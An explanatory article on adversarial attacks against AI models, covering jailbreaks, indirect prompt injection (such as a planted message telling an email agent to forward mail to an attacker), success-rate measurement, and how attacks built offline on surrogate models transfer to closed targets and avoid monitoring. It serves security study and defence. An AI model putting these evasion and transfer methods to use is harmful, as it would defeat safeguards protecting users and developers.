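# Adversarial attacks made offline and reused, and attacks that need live access to a model: risks and disclosure

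## Adversarial attacks and the access an attacker has

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail by choosing its input, such as a photograph, a typed request or a web page that the model will read. The attacker doesn't change the model itself. Attackers can also tamper with the data on which a developer trains a model, but researchers call that poisoning and treat it as a separate problem. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace adversarial attacks to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004, when researchers learned to fool spam filters.

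### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a freely downloadable model that answers questions about images. They adjusted the pixels in a photograph of a dog on stone steps until the signals the model derived from each region came close to those it derived from the same region of a cat photograph. No pixel changed by more than 1.6% of its full brightness range. When they asked the model to describe the altered picture, it described a tabby cat lying on the sunlit steps. They counted an attack as successful only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. With the same limit on pixel changes, the attack succeeded on 38% of 469 pairs of pictures.

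Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as how to make a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, usually by surrounding it with additional text. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works for many requests, and cites "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the early days of ChatGPT. A non-universal jailbreak works for one request or a few.

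People disagree about how much a model has to reveal before an attack counts as a jailbreak. In 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of what appeared to be Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 giving out information on explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

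In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a page or email that an AI agent will read. (An agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a browser or a mailbox.) The attack works because language models receive the user's instructions and the material to work on through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence planted in the material as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues describe a planted message that directs an email assistant to forward some of the user's mail to the attacker. The victim is often the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The person who planted the text takes no part in the conversation and may never see the model's response.

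### What a threat model states

A 38% success rate means little unless one knows what the attacker had to work with. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. The goal might be to make a system unusable, make its answers wrong, extract private information or unlock forbidden uses. Access can mean sending prompts to the model, controlling a document it will read, or changing its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. In this literature, "budget" can mean a limit on how far the attacker may alter the input, or a limit on the attempts, computing time and money the attacker may use.

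Zhang and colleagues are unusually explicit about their threat model. Their attacker wants the model to report a chosen object in place of the real one, has all the model's parameters, and may shift each pixel by a fixed number of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Success depends heavily on that number. Complete replacement succeeded for 8.7% of pairs at two steps, 38.2% at four and 72% at sixteen. They state that the altered picture need not fool any other model or survive compression or resizing. Their percentages therefore measure how fragile this one model is under ideal conditions for the attacker, not the odds of fooling a commercial app.

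The most important detail in a threat model is usually whether the attacker has the model's parameters. An attacker who has them, which is called white-box access, can compute gradients directly. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input (for a picture, each pixel). Each number gives the direction and rate at which the model's output would change if that part changed slightly. The attacker can therefore find the most damaging small changes without trying them one by one.

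Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the use of gradients to a single line:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and J a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. ∇ₓJ is the gradient of that error with respect to the picture. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the same tiny amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Such small steps suffice because their effects add up across pixels. In a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, the change shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, which is large in most pictures, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. In the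 best-known demonstration of this attack, the classifier identified the original picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. Grey-box access lies in between; an attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters. The target model is the model the attacker means to defeat, and a query is an input sent to it whose response the attacker can see.

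The NIST taxonomy uses the term "white-box" somewhat loosely. At one point it requires white-box attackers to know the training data as well as the model, and classes someone who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. Elsewhere it treats any downloadable model as offering white-box access. The looser sense is more useful here, because computing a gradient with respect to an input requires the model but not its training data.

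### Open weights and company interfaces

Whether an attacker can have white-box access depends mostly on how the developer released the model. Some developers release open-weight models, such as Qwen3-VL, whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download. Anyone who downloads such a model can compute gradients and run it as many times as their hardware allows, with nobody watching. They may not need a jailbreak, since further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse. The developer can publish a better version but cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

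Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, so customers reach it through Anthropic's interface and never hold the parameters. Because every query passes through the company's computers, the company can log the traffic, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Vassilev and colleagues list further measures, including checking customers' identities, capping the number of queries and withholding the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words, since attackers can use those probabilities to judge how close an attempt came. Such measures can also hinder legitimate users.

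A company can also withdraw a product or change its safeguards while it is in use. CNAS describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak, and Anthropic responded by temporarily cutting off public access. Few changes are that drastic. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's safeguards had at launch.

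Those safeguards are largely separate from the model. A deployed system often combines a language model with classifiers, which sort text into acceptable and harmful. A classifier can be an additional model or a small component that reads the main model's internal signals. Some classifiers screen what the user sends, and others screen what the model is about to send back. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Anthropic that judges each response together with the conversation that led to it, because an earlier version judged outputs in isolation and attackers could exploit that. Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of compute, so a classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more.

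Anthropic describes its classifiers' threshold for blocking requests as an adjustable safety margin. The classifiers block some harmless and low-risk requests so that the company can be more confident of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

An attacker facing such a system has to get a harmful answer out of the main model and also get the exchange past the classifiers. This is harder but still possible, because classifiers are themselves machine-learning models, open to the same sorts of attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. Tests of a model on its own do not show how well the product containing it resists attack.

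### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers usually report how well an attack works as a single percentage, the attack success rate. This number is hard to interpret because papers differ on what they count.

Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden test requests 20 times, and 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. The attack has worked on 5% of attempts. If all the successes fell on the same five requests, it has also worked on 5% of requests. But if each request succeeded once, the attacker has an answer to every request, and the rate by request is 100%. Conversely, an attack that worked on 5% of test requests may have succeeded in only five of 2,000 attempts, or 0.25%.

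Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the term itself misleads: it suggests a share of attacks, while the published figures reflect the share of goals met, and papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. The effect of extra attempts is easy to work out in the simplest case. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

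1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds, although no individual attempt has become more effective.

Published comparisons have gone wrong by allowing one attack more attempts than another. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method based on gradients. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, whereas the rival was allowed only one. With 392 responses, a request that yields a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of yielding at least one. They also sent plain forbidden requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, an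 older open-weight model from Meta. They sent each request 50 times at a setting that makes the model's output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison scored 88% on that model. Plain repetition therefore came close to the best of those methods, though the two studies judged success somewhat differently, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure.

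Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can greatly overestimate an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures from February 2026 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, the attack's success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 99% before the 25th. The most likely explanation is that some test cases were easy to attack while others resisted no matter how often the attacker tried. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

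A person, or more often a program, also has to judge whether a response counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the responses in several ways. One attack translated the forbidden requests into languages that are rare in training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of test cases (where a case is one request put to one model) according to a scorer that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% according to a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English. Differences between scorers can thus be far larger than the differences between attacks that papers set out to measure.

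### Where the attack was made

A threat model may omit how the attacker produced the finished input, and the label "black-box" does not make this clear. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, apply the label both to attackers who query the target and adjust their input to its responses, and to attackers who build the attack on another model without querying the target and rely on it to transfer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes how the second kind of attack could work with images. Many products use a published vision encoder, the component that converts an image into numbers for the language model. An attacker can build a deceptive image offline, with full white-box access to the encoder, and then use it on any product that contains the same encoder.

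If an attacker makes an adversarial image offline, the company whose product it targets has no traffic to inspect and no account to close until the image arrives. An attacker who needs thousands of queries to make an image leaves thousands of entries in the company's logs. The two images might do the same damage when used. Does it matter, then, whether the attacker queried the product while making the image?

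## Access while making an attack and access while using it

Access to the model matters while the attacker is making the image, because that is when the company's logs could reveal the attacker. Once the image is finished, the damage it can do depends on other factors.

Construction queries are the queries an attacker sends to the target while building the attack. A submission is each time anyone sends the finished attack to the target. Reach is how many inputs and models one finished attack works on, and how many people use it. Suppose someone sends a chatbot 3,000 queries while refining a prompt until it stops refusing, then posts the prompt on a forum, where 500 readers each use it twice. That makes 3,000 construction queries, 1,000 submissions and 500 users besides the author. If the author had developed the prompt on a downloaded model instead, there would have been no construction queries,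 but the other figures could have been the same.

The author of an offline-generated attack builds it without querying the target. The author of a live-access attack queries the target and changes the attack based on the responses. Both terms describe only how the attack is built, and even an offline-generated attack must reach the target to have any effect. An offline-generated attack will not necessarily work more than once. An attack that does is called "reusable", a term that describes its reach. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, makes the same distinction between building and using an attack. It defines query access as the ability to query the target before sending the final adversarial input.

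An attack can therefore fall into any of four groups:

| | Used once | Reused |
|---|---|---|
| **Built offline** | An image altered on a downloaded model to get past one company's filter | A string of text computed on open-weight models and posted for anyone to add to a request |
| **Built live** | A conversation that the attacker steers according to the model's replies | A jailbreak prompt that its author refined against a chatbot and then posted |

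An attack's row is fixed once the attack is finished, but its column can change years later if its author used it only once and somebody then copies it.

Steered conversations are the hardest attacks to place in the table. Vassilev and colleagues describe one called Crescendo, in which the attacker opens with harmless-looking prompts and works towards the forbidden request over several turns. The attacker builds and uses the attack in the same conversation, so there is no separate final input. Someone could reuse the attacker's messages, but they may no longer fit if the model replies differently.

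Replay means reusing a finished attack, unchanged, on the same model or a different one. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attackers' techniques from an American non-profit research organisation, includes a case in which replay takes especially little effort. Many devices may run identical copies of one model, so an attacker can check an attack on a single copy and then use it on all the others whenever they choose.

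### Universality and transferability

Universality is the degree to which one attack works across many inputs or requests on the same model. Transferability is the degree to which an attack built on one model works on another. Vassilev and colleagues treat them as separate properties, so an attack may have both or only one. As an example of both, they cite a single pattern of small pixel changes that made an image classifier mislabel most pictures and also worked on classifiers with other designs.

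An attack can transfer well without being universal. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) studied models that read a record of a network connection and decide whether it is malicious. Li trained a small conventional classifier on public data as the surrogate and used it to work out changes to each record, altering only features that the sender controls, such as the number of packets sent. Li then tested the same altered records on seven language models and two conventional classifiers. Each change worked only for the record it was made for, but the altered records often fooled models built quite differently from the surrogate.

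How often they did so depended heavily on the target. On one dataset the language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM, a conventional classifier, while on another LightGBM was 1.43 times as vulnerable as the language models. It therefore makes little sense to call an attack transferable without naming the models it transfers to. Li also did not check that anyone could send real traffic matching the records, and some packet counts may have been fractions.

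Universal attacks that don't transfer are harder to find in the literature. The nearest example is a backdoor phrase. Vassilev and colleagues explain that someone who tampers with a model's training data can plant a word or phrase that later acts as a universal jailbreak. The phrase should fail on models that weren't trained on the tampered data, although this is an inference from how backdoors work, not a measured result. However, two developers who collected the same poisoned web pages could end up with the same backdoor.

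An attack can be usable by many people even if it is neither universal nor transferable. For example, a prompt might unlock only one dangerous answer on one chatbot, but anyone with an account there can paste it in.

### Published definitions of the attacker's access

Under Awad and colleagues' strict rule for transfer attacks, the attacker sends the target no queries while generating the attack. This matches the definition of an offline-generated attack above, and neither covers what happens afterwards.

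An attacker who sends no queries may still know a good deal about the target. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) defines a "non-interactive" attacker, who knows the target's architecture and training procedure but can't query it, and an "interactive" one, who can also query it. Li's attacker has labelled public data that resembles the target's. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows neither the architecture nor the parameters and never sees an output. Success rates from these three zero-query settings shouldn't be ranked together, because an attacker who can train a close copy of the target ought to do better than one who has to guess its design.

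Miller and Vosoughi also show that an attacker can experiment without access to the target. They saved copies of their surrogates at successive stages of training and built attacks on each copy. For all but one of their attack methods, the same stage produced the most effective attacks on every target they tried. An attacker could therefore find the best copy by testing the copies on other models. In a test on small pictures from ten categories, pictures altered using a partly trained surrogate reduced one target's accuracy to 2.24%, compared with 15.87% when the surrogate was fully trained.

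The names for these settings are inconsistent. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls an attacker who can query the target "black-box" and one who can't "blind". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses "black-box" only for attackers with no access at all and calls those who can query "grey-box". The number of queries is a safer guide to an attacker's access than the label.

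*PUBDEF* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) defines a "transfer attack with public models", in which the attacker can download any public model trained for the same task and use it as a surrogate, but cannot train or fine-tune one. Awad and colleagues impose no such limit on the attacker's resources. The attacker in *PUBDEF* may submit "one or more" adversarial inputs to the target but may not run an attack that relies on many queries. Sitawarin and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to tasks such as authentication and malware detection, where a failed attempt may expose the attacker at once, and to systems whose other defences already stop repeated querying. The restriction therefore assumes that the defender will detect or block repeated queries, and a real attacker has no reason to follow it if monitoring is poor.

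"One or more" also leaves the boundary between submitting and querying unclear. An attacker who prepares 20 images offline and submits them in turn until one gets through is conducting a live search, though a very short one, because the attacker uses each result to decide whether to continue. A single test to confirm a finished image is different, because the image would have been the same whatever the response. It is best to count such a test as a submission and still call the image offline-generated. MITRE warns that these tests may be hard to detect because they need very few queries, or none if the attacker has a copy of the model.

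Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control or access. For language models, the categories are query access, control of the training data, control of the model, and control of material the model will read. Query access covers both someone who refines a prompt over a thousand attempts and someone who pastes in a prompt from a forum. For image classifiers, they group attacks that transfer from a surrogate model separately, but this group includes both surrogates trained on the target's responses and surrogates made without querying it. These categories are useful for deciding which parts of a system to protect, but they don't show whether the target's owner could have seen an attack being prepared.

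MITRE comes closer by separating three uses of a model's interface: gathering information about the model, preparing an attack, and delivering it. It also notes that some of the preparation is hard to counter because attackers can do it offline.

### Hard cases

A jailbreak prompt found by live search and then posted online is a live-access attack for its author and an offline one for its readers, who send no queries before they use it. The developer had a chance to notice the author's search, but has no such chance before a reader uses the finished prompt. A reader who meets a refusal and starts editing the prompt is conducting a live search of their own. The labels also depend on which model is the target. Vassilev and colleagues mention automatically generated jailbreaks that may transfer from the model used in the search to other companies' closed models. The search is live for the company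 whose model received the queries, but the resulting prompt is offline-generated for the other companies.

An attack that uses a surrogate trained on the target's own answers is a live-access attack. The attacker may compute the final image or prompt in private, but the computation depends on the target's earlier answers. Suya and colleagues call attacks that use both a surrogate and queries to the target "hybrid". The term is fair, but it can obscure the fact that the target's owner could observe the queries. The owner might still not suspect anything, because the training queries may look like ordinary questions and need not contain any attack. If the attacker later gives the surrogate away, people who use it to build new attacks without querying the target are working offline.

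An attacker targeting an open-weight model may already have a copy of it to test inputs on. This testing can reasonably be counted as live access when the question is how much the attacker can learn. Suya and colleagues classify a related case this way, in which the model runs on the attacker's hardware inside an encrypted enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the parameters but allows unlimited queries. When the question is who might notice, the attack is better treated as offline-generated, with the attacker's copy as a perfect surrogate for the copy that someone else has deployed. The attack may still fail on the deployed product if the company has added classifiers that the attacker doesn't have. If the attacker only wants forbidden answers from their own copy, no other operator could detect the attack, so the distinction has no practical consequence.

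The type of algorithm also doesn't determine whether an attack needs live access to its target. One of Li's methods is query-based. It uses only the scores that a model returns, as an attacker would against a commercial interface, and needs 410 evaluations to alter each record. Li ran all of them on the surrogate, so the target received no queries.

Many products are fine-tuned from a public base model, meaning that a company has downloaded the model and trained it further. An attack built on the base model without querying the product is offline-generated, and it has to transfer to the product because further training has changed the parameters. Other companies rent access to a closed model from its developer. MITRE points out that applications built on the same rented model share its weaknesses, so an attacker can look for jailbreaks through the developer's interface and then use them against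 the applications. The model's developer could see that search in its logs. The company that runs the application would see only the finished prompt, so from its side the attack is offline-generated.

An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page may have no account with the developer of the AI agent that will read it. Suya and colleagues describe this sort of one-way contact through an unwitting victim as having no interactive access. The attack is offline-generated as long as the attacker sees no responses, whether or not they have an account. An attacker with a subscription to the same agent could try the page first and revise it when the agent ignored the instruction. An attacker without a subscription may also get feedback. If the instruction tells the agent to forward an email to the attacker, the email's arrival is a response, and an attacker who rewrites the page until emails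 start arriving has built the attack live. The count of submissions is also unusual, because the attacker publishes one page and every user whose agent opens it submits the attack on the attacker's behalf.

Researchers can train one model to attack others. Vassilev and colleagues describe a set-up in which an attacker model writes jailbreaks for a target, a judge model scores the target's answers, and the scores are used to train the attacker. The trained attacker is a reusable attack artefact, but reusing it is not replay, since it can write a new prompt each time. If it writes prompts for a new target without seeing any of that target's answers, they are offline-generated with respect to that target, even though training the attacker took many queries to an earlier one. The attack is live if the attacker uses each refusal to write another prompt, and the new target's owner can then observe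 the attack as it happens.

### Which count matters for which question

The target's owner can catch an attacker who is still building an attack only if some of the queries used to build it go to a monitored system. A large number of such queries creates an opportunity for detection but doesn't guarantee it. MITRE describes commercial services that resell access to AI models and spread their customers' traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to pick out.

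The more work the author leaves to later users, the more skill they need. They can simply paste in a finished prompt. If they have attack code, they must get it running, often on expensive hardware, and choose suitable surrogates. If they have only a research paper, they must also write the code. MITRE expects attackers to look for an existing implementation first and to write their own only if necessary. How the attack was built doesn't matter to someone who has the finished prompt, but it does to someone who has only the code, because a live method requires an account that stays open throughout the search, while an offline method requires a surrogate similar enough to the target.

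How widely an attack does harm depends on how many requests it works for, how many models it works on, and how many people have it. A prompt that took 3,000 closely monitored queries to build can do far more harm than an image made in complete secrecy if the prompt spreads and the image gets past one filter once.

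## Why an attack built on one model works on another

An attacker who builds an attack offline for a closed model relies on the target making the same mistake as the surrogate. Researchers have mostly tried to explain why this works by studying image classifiers, because a change to a picture is a list of numbers and its effect is easy to calculate.

### Attacking with another model's gradient

Call the change to the picture d, with one entry for each pixel value. The attacker wants to raise the target's loss, the measure of error written as J earlier. If g_T is the target's gradient, a small change raises the target's loss by about

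d · g_T

which means multiplying each pixel's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results. An attacker with the target's parameters would point d along g_T. An attacker without them can only point d along the surrogate's gradient, g_S. The rise is then

e × |g_T| × cos θ

where e is the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), |g_T| is the length of the target's gradient, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and pointed out that the cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer. The formula differs slightly for attacks that limit each pixel's change separately, but alignment matters there too.

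Suppose the size of the change, e, is 0.5, the length of the target's gradient, |g_T|, is 4, and the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 0.25. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. A change of the same size along the target's own gradient would raise it by 2.0. If the label flips only when the loss has risen by 1.5, the direct attack works and the transferred one fails. The transferred attack needs an e of 1.5 to work, and the direct attack needs 0.375. An attacker can make up for a poorly aligned surrogate with a larger change, but people are more likely to notice a larger change.

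The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the change. This is reasonable for tiny changes, and for larger ones if the loss curves very little. The assumption soon fails in large image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The average cosine between two models' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, so the formula implies that a transferred attack needs a change 25 to 100 times as large as a direct one.

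Transfer was common. Liu and colleagues started with 100 pictures that all five models classified correctly, and altered them by about 23 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel. Models not used to build the attack then got only 5% to 39% of the pictures right. Random noise of about the same size left 67% to 86% right, so the direction of the change mattered. With changes of only one or two steps, the pictures still fooled the model they were built on, but the other models got at least 84% right.

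To see why, the researchers took one picture and mapped the labels each model gave as they moved away from it, along one model's gradient or in a random perpendicular direction. The edges of the region with the correct label lay close together in all five models. One model also had a small hole inside that region, where it alone gave a wrong answer. A small change to the picture can land in such a hole and fool only that model, while a larger one crosses the edge that the models share. Moving against the gradient should have raised the model's confidence in the right answer, but it left the region sooner than moving in a random direction did, so the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what happens further away.

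### Sensitive targets and smooth surrogates

The formula also implies that a target with a larger gradient is easier to attack, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues tested this by training six types of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They made a simple version of each type and a complex one, which was freer to fit the details of the training data. Targets and surrogates were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker sent no queries. For every type whose gradient they could compute, the complex version had larger gradients and was easier to attack.

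The simple versions made better surrogates. A complex model's loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes, so an attack can get stuck on a local peak that other models don't have. A simple model's loss is smoother, and a change that raises it is more likely to also raise the target's loss. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. As expected, attacks kept more of their effect when the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned. The main results also held for software that detects malicious Android apps.

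Miller and Vosoughi give much the same explanation for the success of their partly trained surrogates, saying that the loss has less curvature and fewer local peaks early in training. The advantage over fully trained surrogates was smaller on ImageNet than on small images. With one of the five surrogate designs, the fully trained version did slightly better against three of the five targets.

Some targets are fooled for reasons that have little to do with the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that most of their attacks also fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient that could align with the surrogate's. One tree checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly will cross many such thresholds by accident. In the malware test,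 where the attacker could change only a few features of each app, random forests resisted the attacks much better.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models have similar boundaries because they learn the same faint patterns from their training pictures. A classifier uses any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not a person would notice it. The researchers call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label in ordinary pictures but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong label. If two models rely on the same non-robust features, a change that reverses those features fools both.

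To test this, they altered training pictures slightly so that an ordinary classifier put them in the wrong category, and then relabelled them with that category. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, so guessing would get 10% right. The new classifier got 63.3% right when they picked the wrong categories at random, and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. A classifier trained normally got 95.3% right.

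The 43.7% is the more striking result. Under the fixed rule, everything a person could see in the training pictures was consistently paired with the wrong label, so a classifier that relied on it would have done worse than chance. The trained classifier must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five designs of classifier on the relabelled pictures. Transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that learned the most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but the result matches what the theory predicts. The researchers accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes.

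These patterns may not be fully general. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were much less useful to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They regard the features as shortcuts that suit one style of training. If they are right, attacks that depend on these features should transfer less well between models trained in different ways.

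### How much of the weakness is shared

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to measure how much two models' weaknesses overlap by counting the mutually perpendicular directions in which a change fools a model. There can be many, because up to 1/c² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of c with the gradient. In the worked example, a change of length 1.5 needs a cosine of 0.25 to flip the label, so up to 16 perpendicular changes could each flip it.

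For two simple networks that read handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 such directions per picture on the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the averages were 15 and 2. Even so, when they picked changes at random from the space that the 15 directions span, 63% fooled the target. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) has since measured the distance to a single model's boundary and found that it grows smoothly from the nearest perpendicular direction to the next. This is consistent with a broad weak region, but it doesn't show that two models share one.

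Tramèr and colleagues also found that two models' boundaries were usually closer to each other than to the original picture, so a change that goes a little beyond the surrogate's boundary is likely to cross the target's too. But they also constructed a set of modified digits on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, which shows that two models can both be accurate and easy to attack without sharing the same weaknesses.

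### Chosen answers and multiple surrogates

Making another model give a particular wrong answer is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues altered pictures using one model to get a chosen label, other models gave that label at most 4% of the time, and larger changes barely helped. To cause any error, a change only has to move the picture out of the region where the target model is right, and the edges of that region are similar across models. To get a chosen label, the change must also move the picture into the region for that label, and the labels beyond the edge differ from model to model. In the plane that the researchers mapped around one picture, no model gave more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

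The researchers had more success building each picture on four models at once. They adjusted it until the models' averaged output favoured the chosen label, then tested it on the fifth model. That model gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the pictures, depending on which model had been left out. When any wrong label would do, the fifth model labelled at most 6% of the pictures correctly, even though the changes to the pictures were smaller than in attacks built on one model.

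A change that has to work on four models can't rely on the quirks of one. The formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose the cosine between any two models' gradients is 0.25, including the target's, and the attacker averages the gradients of k surrogates after scaling them to the same length. The cosine between that average and the target's gradient is

0.25 × √k / √(1 + 0.25 × (k − 1))

With four surrogates the cosine is about 0.38, so the attacker in the worked example needs a change of about 1.0 instead of 1.5. Each additional surrogate raises the cosine by less, and it never exceeds 0.5. The success of real attacks also depends on how the attacker searches. Liu and colleagues got chosen labels to transfer by adjusting the pictures over 100 rounds, but a single step along the combined gradient almost never worked.

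### Surrogates that resist attack

In adversarial training, a developer trains a model on attacked pictures so that it learns to classify them correctly. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that models trained this way make good surrogates, even though they are harder to attack. They built attacks on four small designs, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and tried the attacks on eight larger designs, also in both versions. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the targets still classified correctly, so a lower number means better transfer.

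| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| **Adversarially trained** | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both kinds of target, but by only about six points against ordinary targets, compared with 35 points against adversarially trained ones. An attacker therefore gains most from such a surrogate when the target's developer has used the same defence. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because adversarially trained models are less accurate even on unaltered pictures, generally getting 59% to 69% of them right in this study.

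Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes models rely on features that other models also use. In a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary model relied on feather texture and bits of background, while the adversarially trained one relied on the head, body and legs. Their explanation is plausible, but a few example pictures can't establish it. It suggests that faint patterns are only part of the reason attacks transfer. The models were trained against changes of up to two brightness steps, and the attacks used up to 16, which may be enough to disrupt features that withstand smaller changes. Closely related designs, such as a smaller and a larger version of the same network, shared weaknesses even without adversarial training.

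### Tests on commercial services

Laboratory tests usually give the attacker advantages that are hard to get in practice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, point out that the surrogate is usually trained on the same pictures as the target, and that many tests leave out the resizing and cropping that a deployed classifier performs. Restoring those steps made little difference in their test. On pictures that the targets had all classified correctly before the attack, a basic attack built on one common model left the targets 87.8% accurate with resizing and cropping and 86.2% accurate without. The attacker's method mattered far more. The best combination of techniques, which included shifting the picture and adding noise during the search, left an average accuracy of 42.4% across ten surrogates.

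Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method to the same 200 pictures. The services return several labels per picture, from vocabularies much larger than the surrogate's, so the researchers had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct. On average, Google's service failed to recognise the original object in 23% of the altered pictures, Baidu's in 19%, Amazon's in 7% and Alibaba's in 6%. The services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 3% to 10% of the pictures.

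These averages include many poor combinations, so they describe an attacker who picks a method at random. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack caused more errors than its many-step version, probably because the longer search exploits more of the surrogate's peculiarities. Surrogates pretrained on a large image collection caused fewer errors overall, but more often made the services give the same wrong label as the surrogate. A single measure of similarity between surrogate and target seems unlikely to explain both results.

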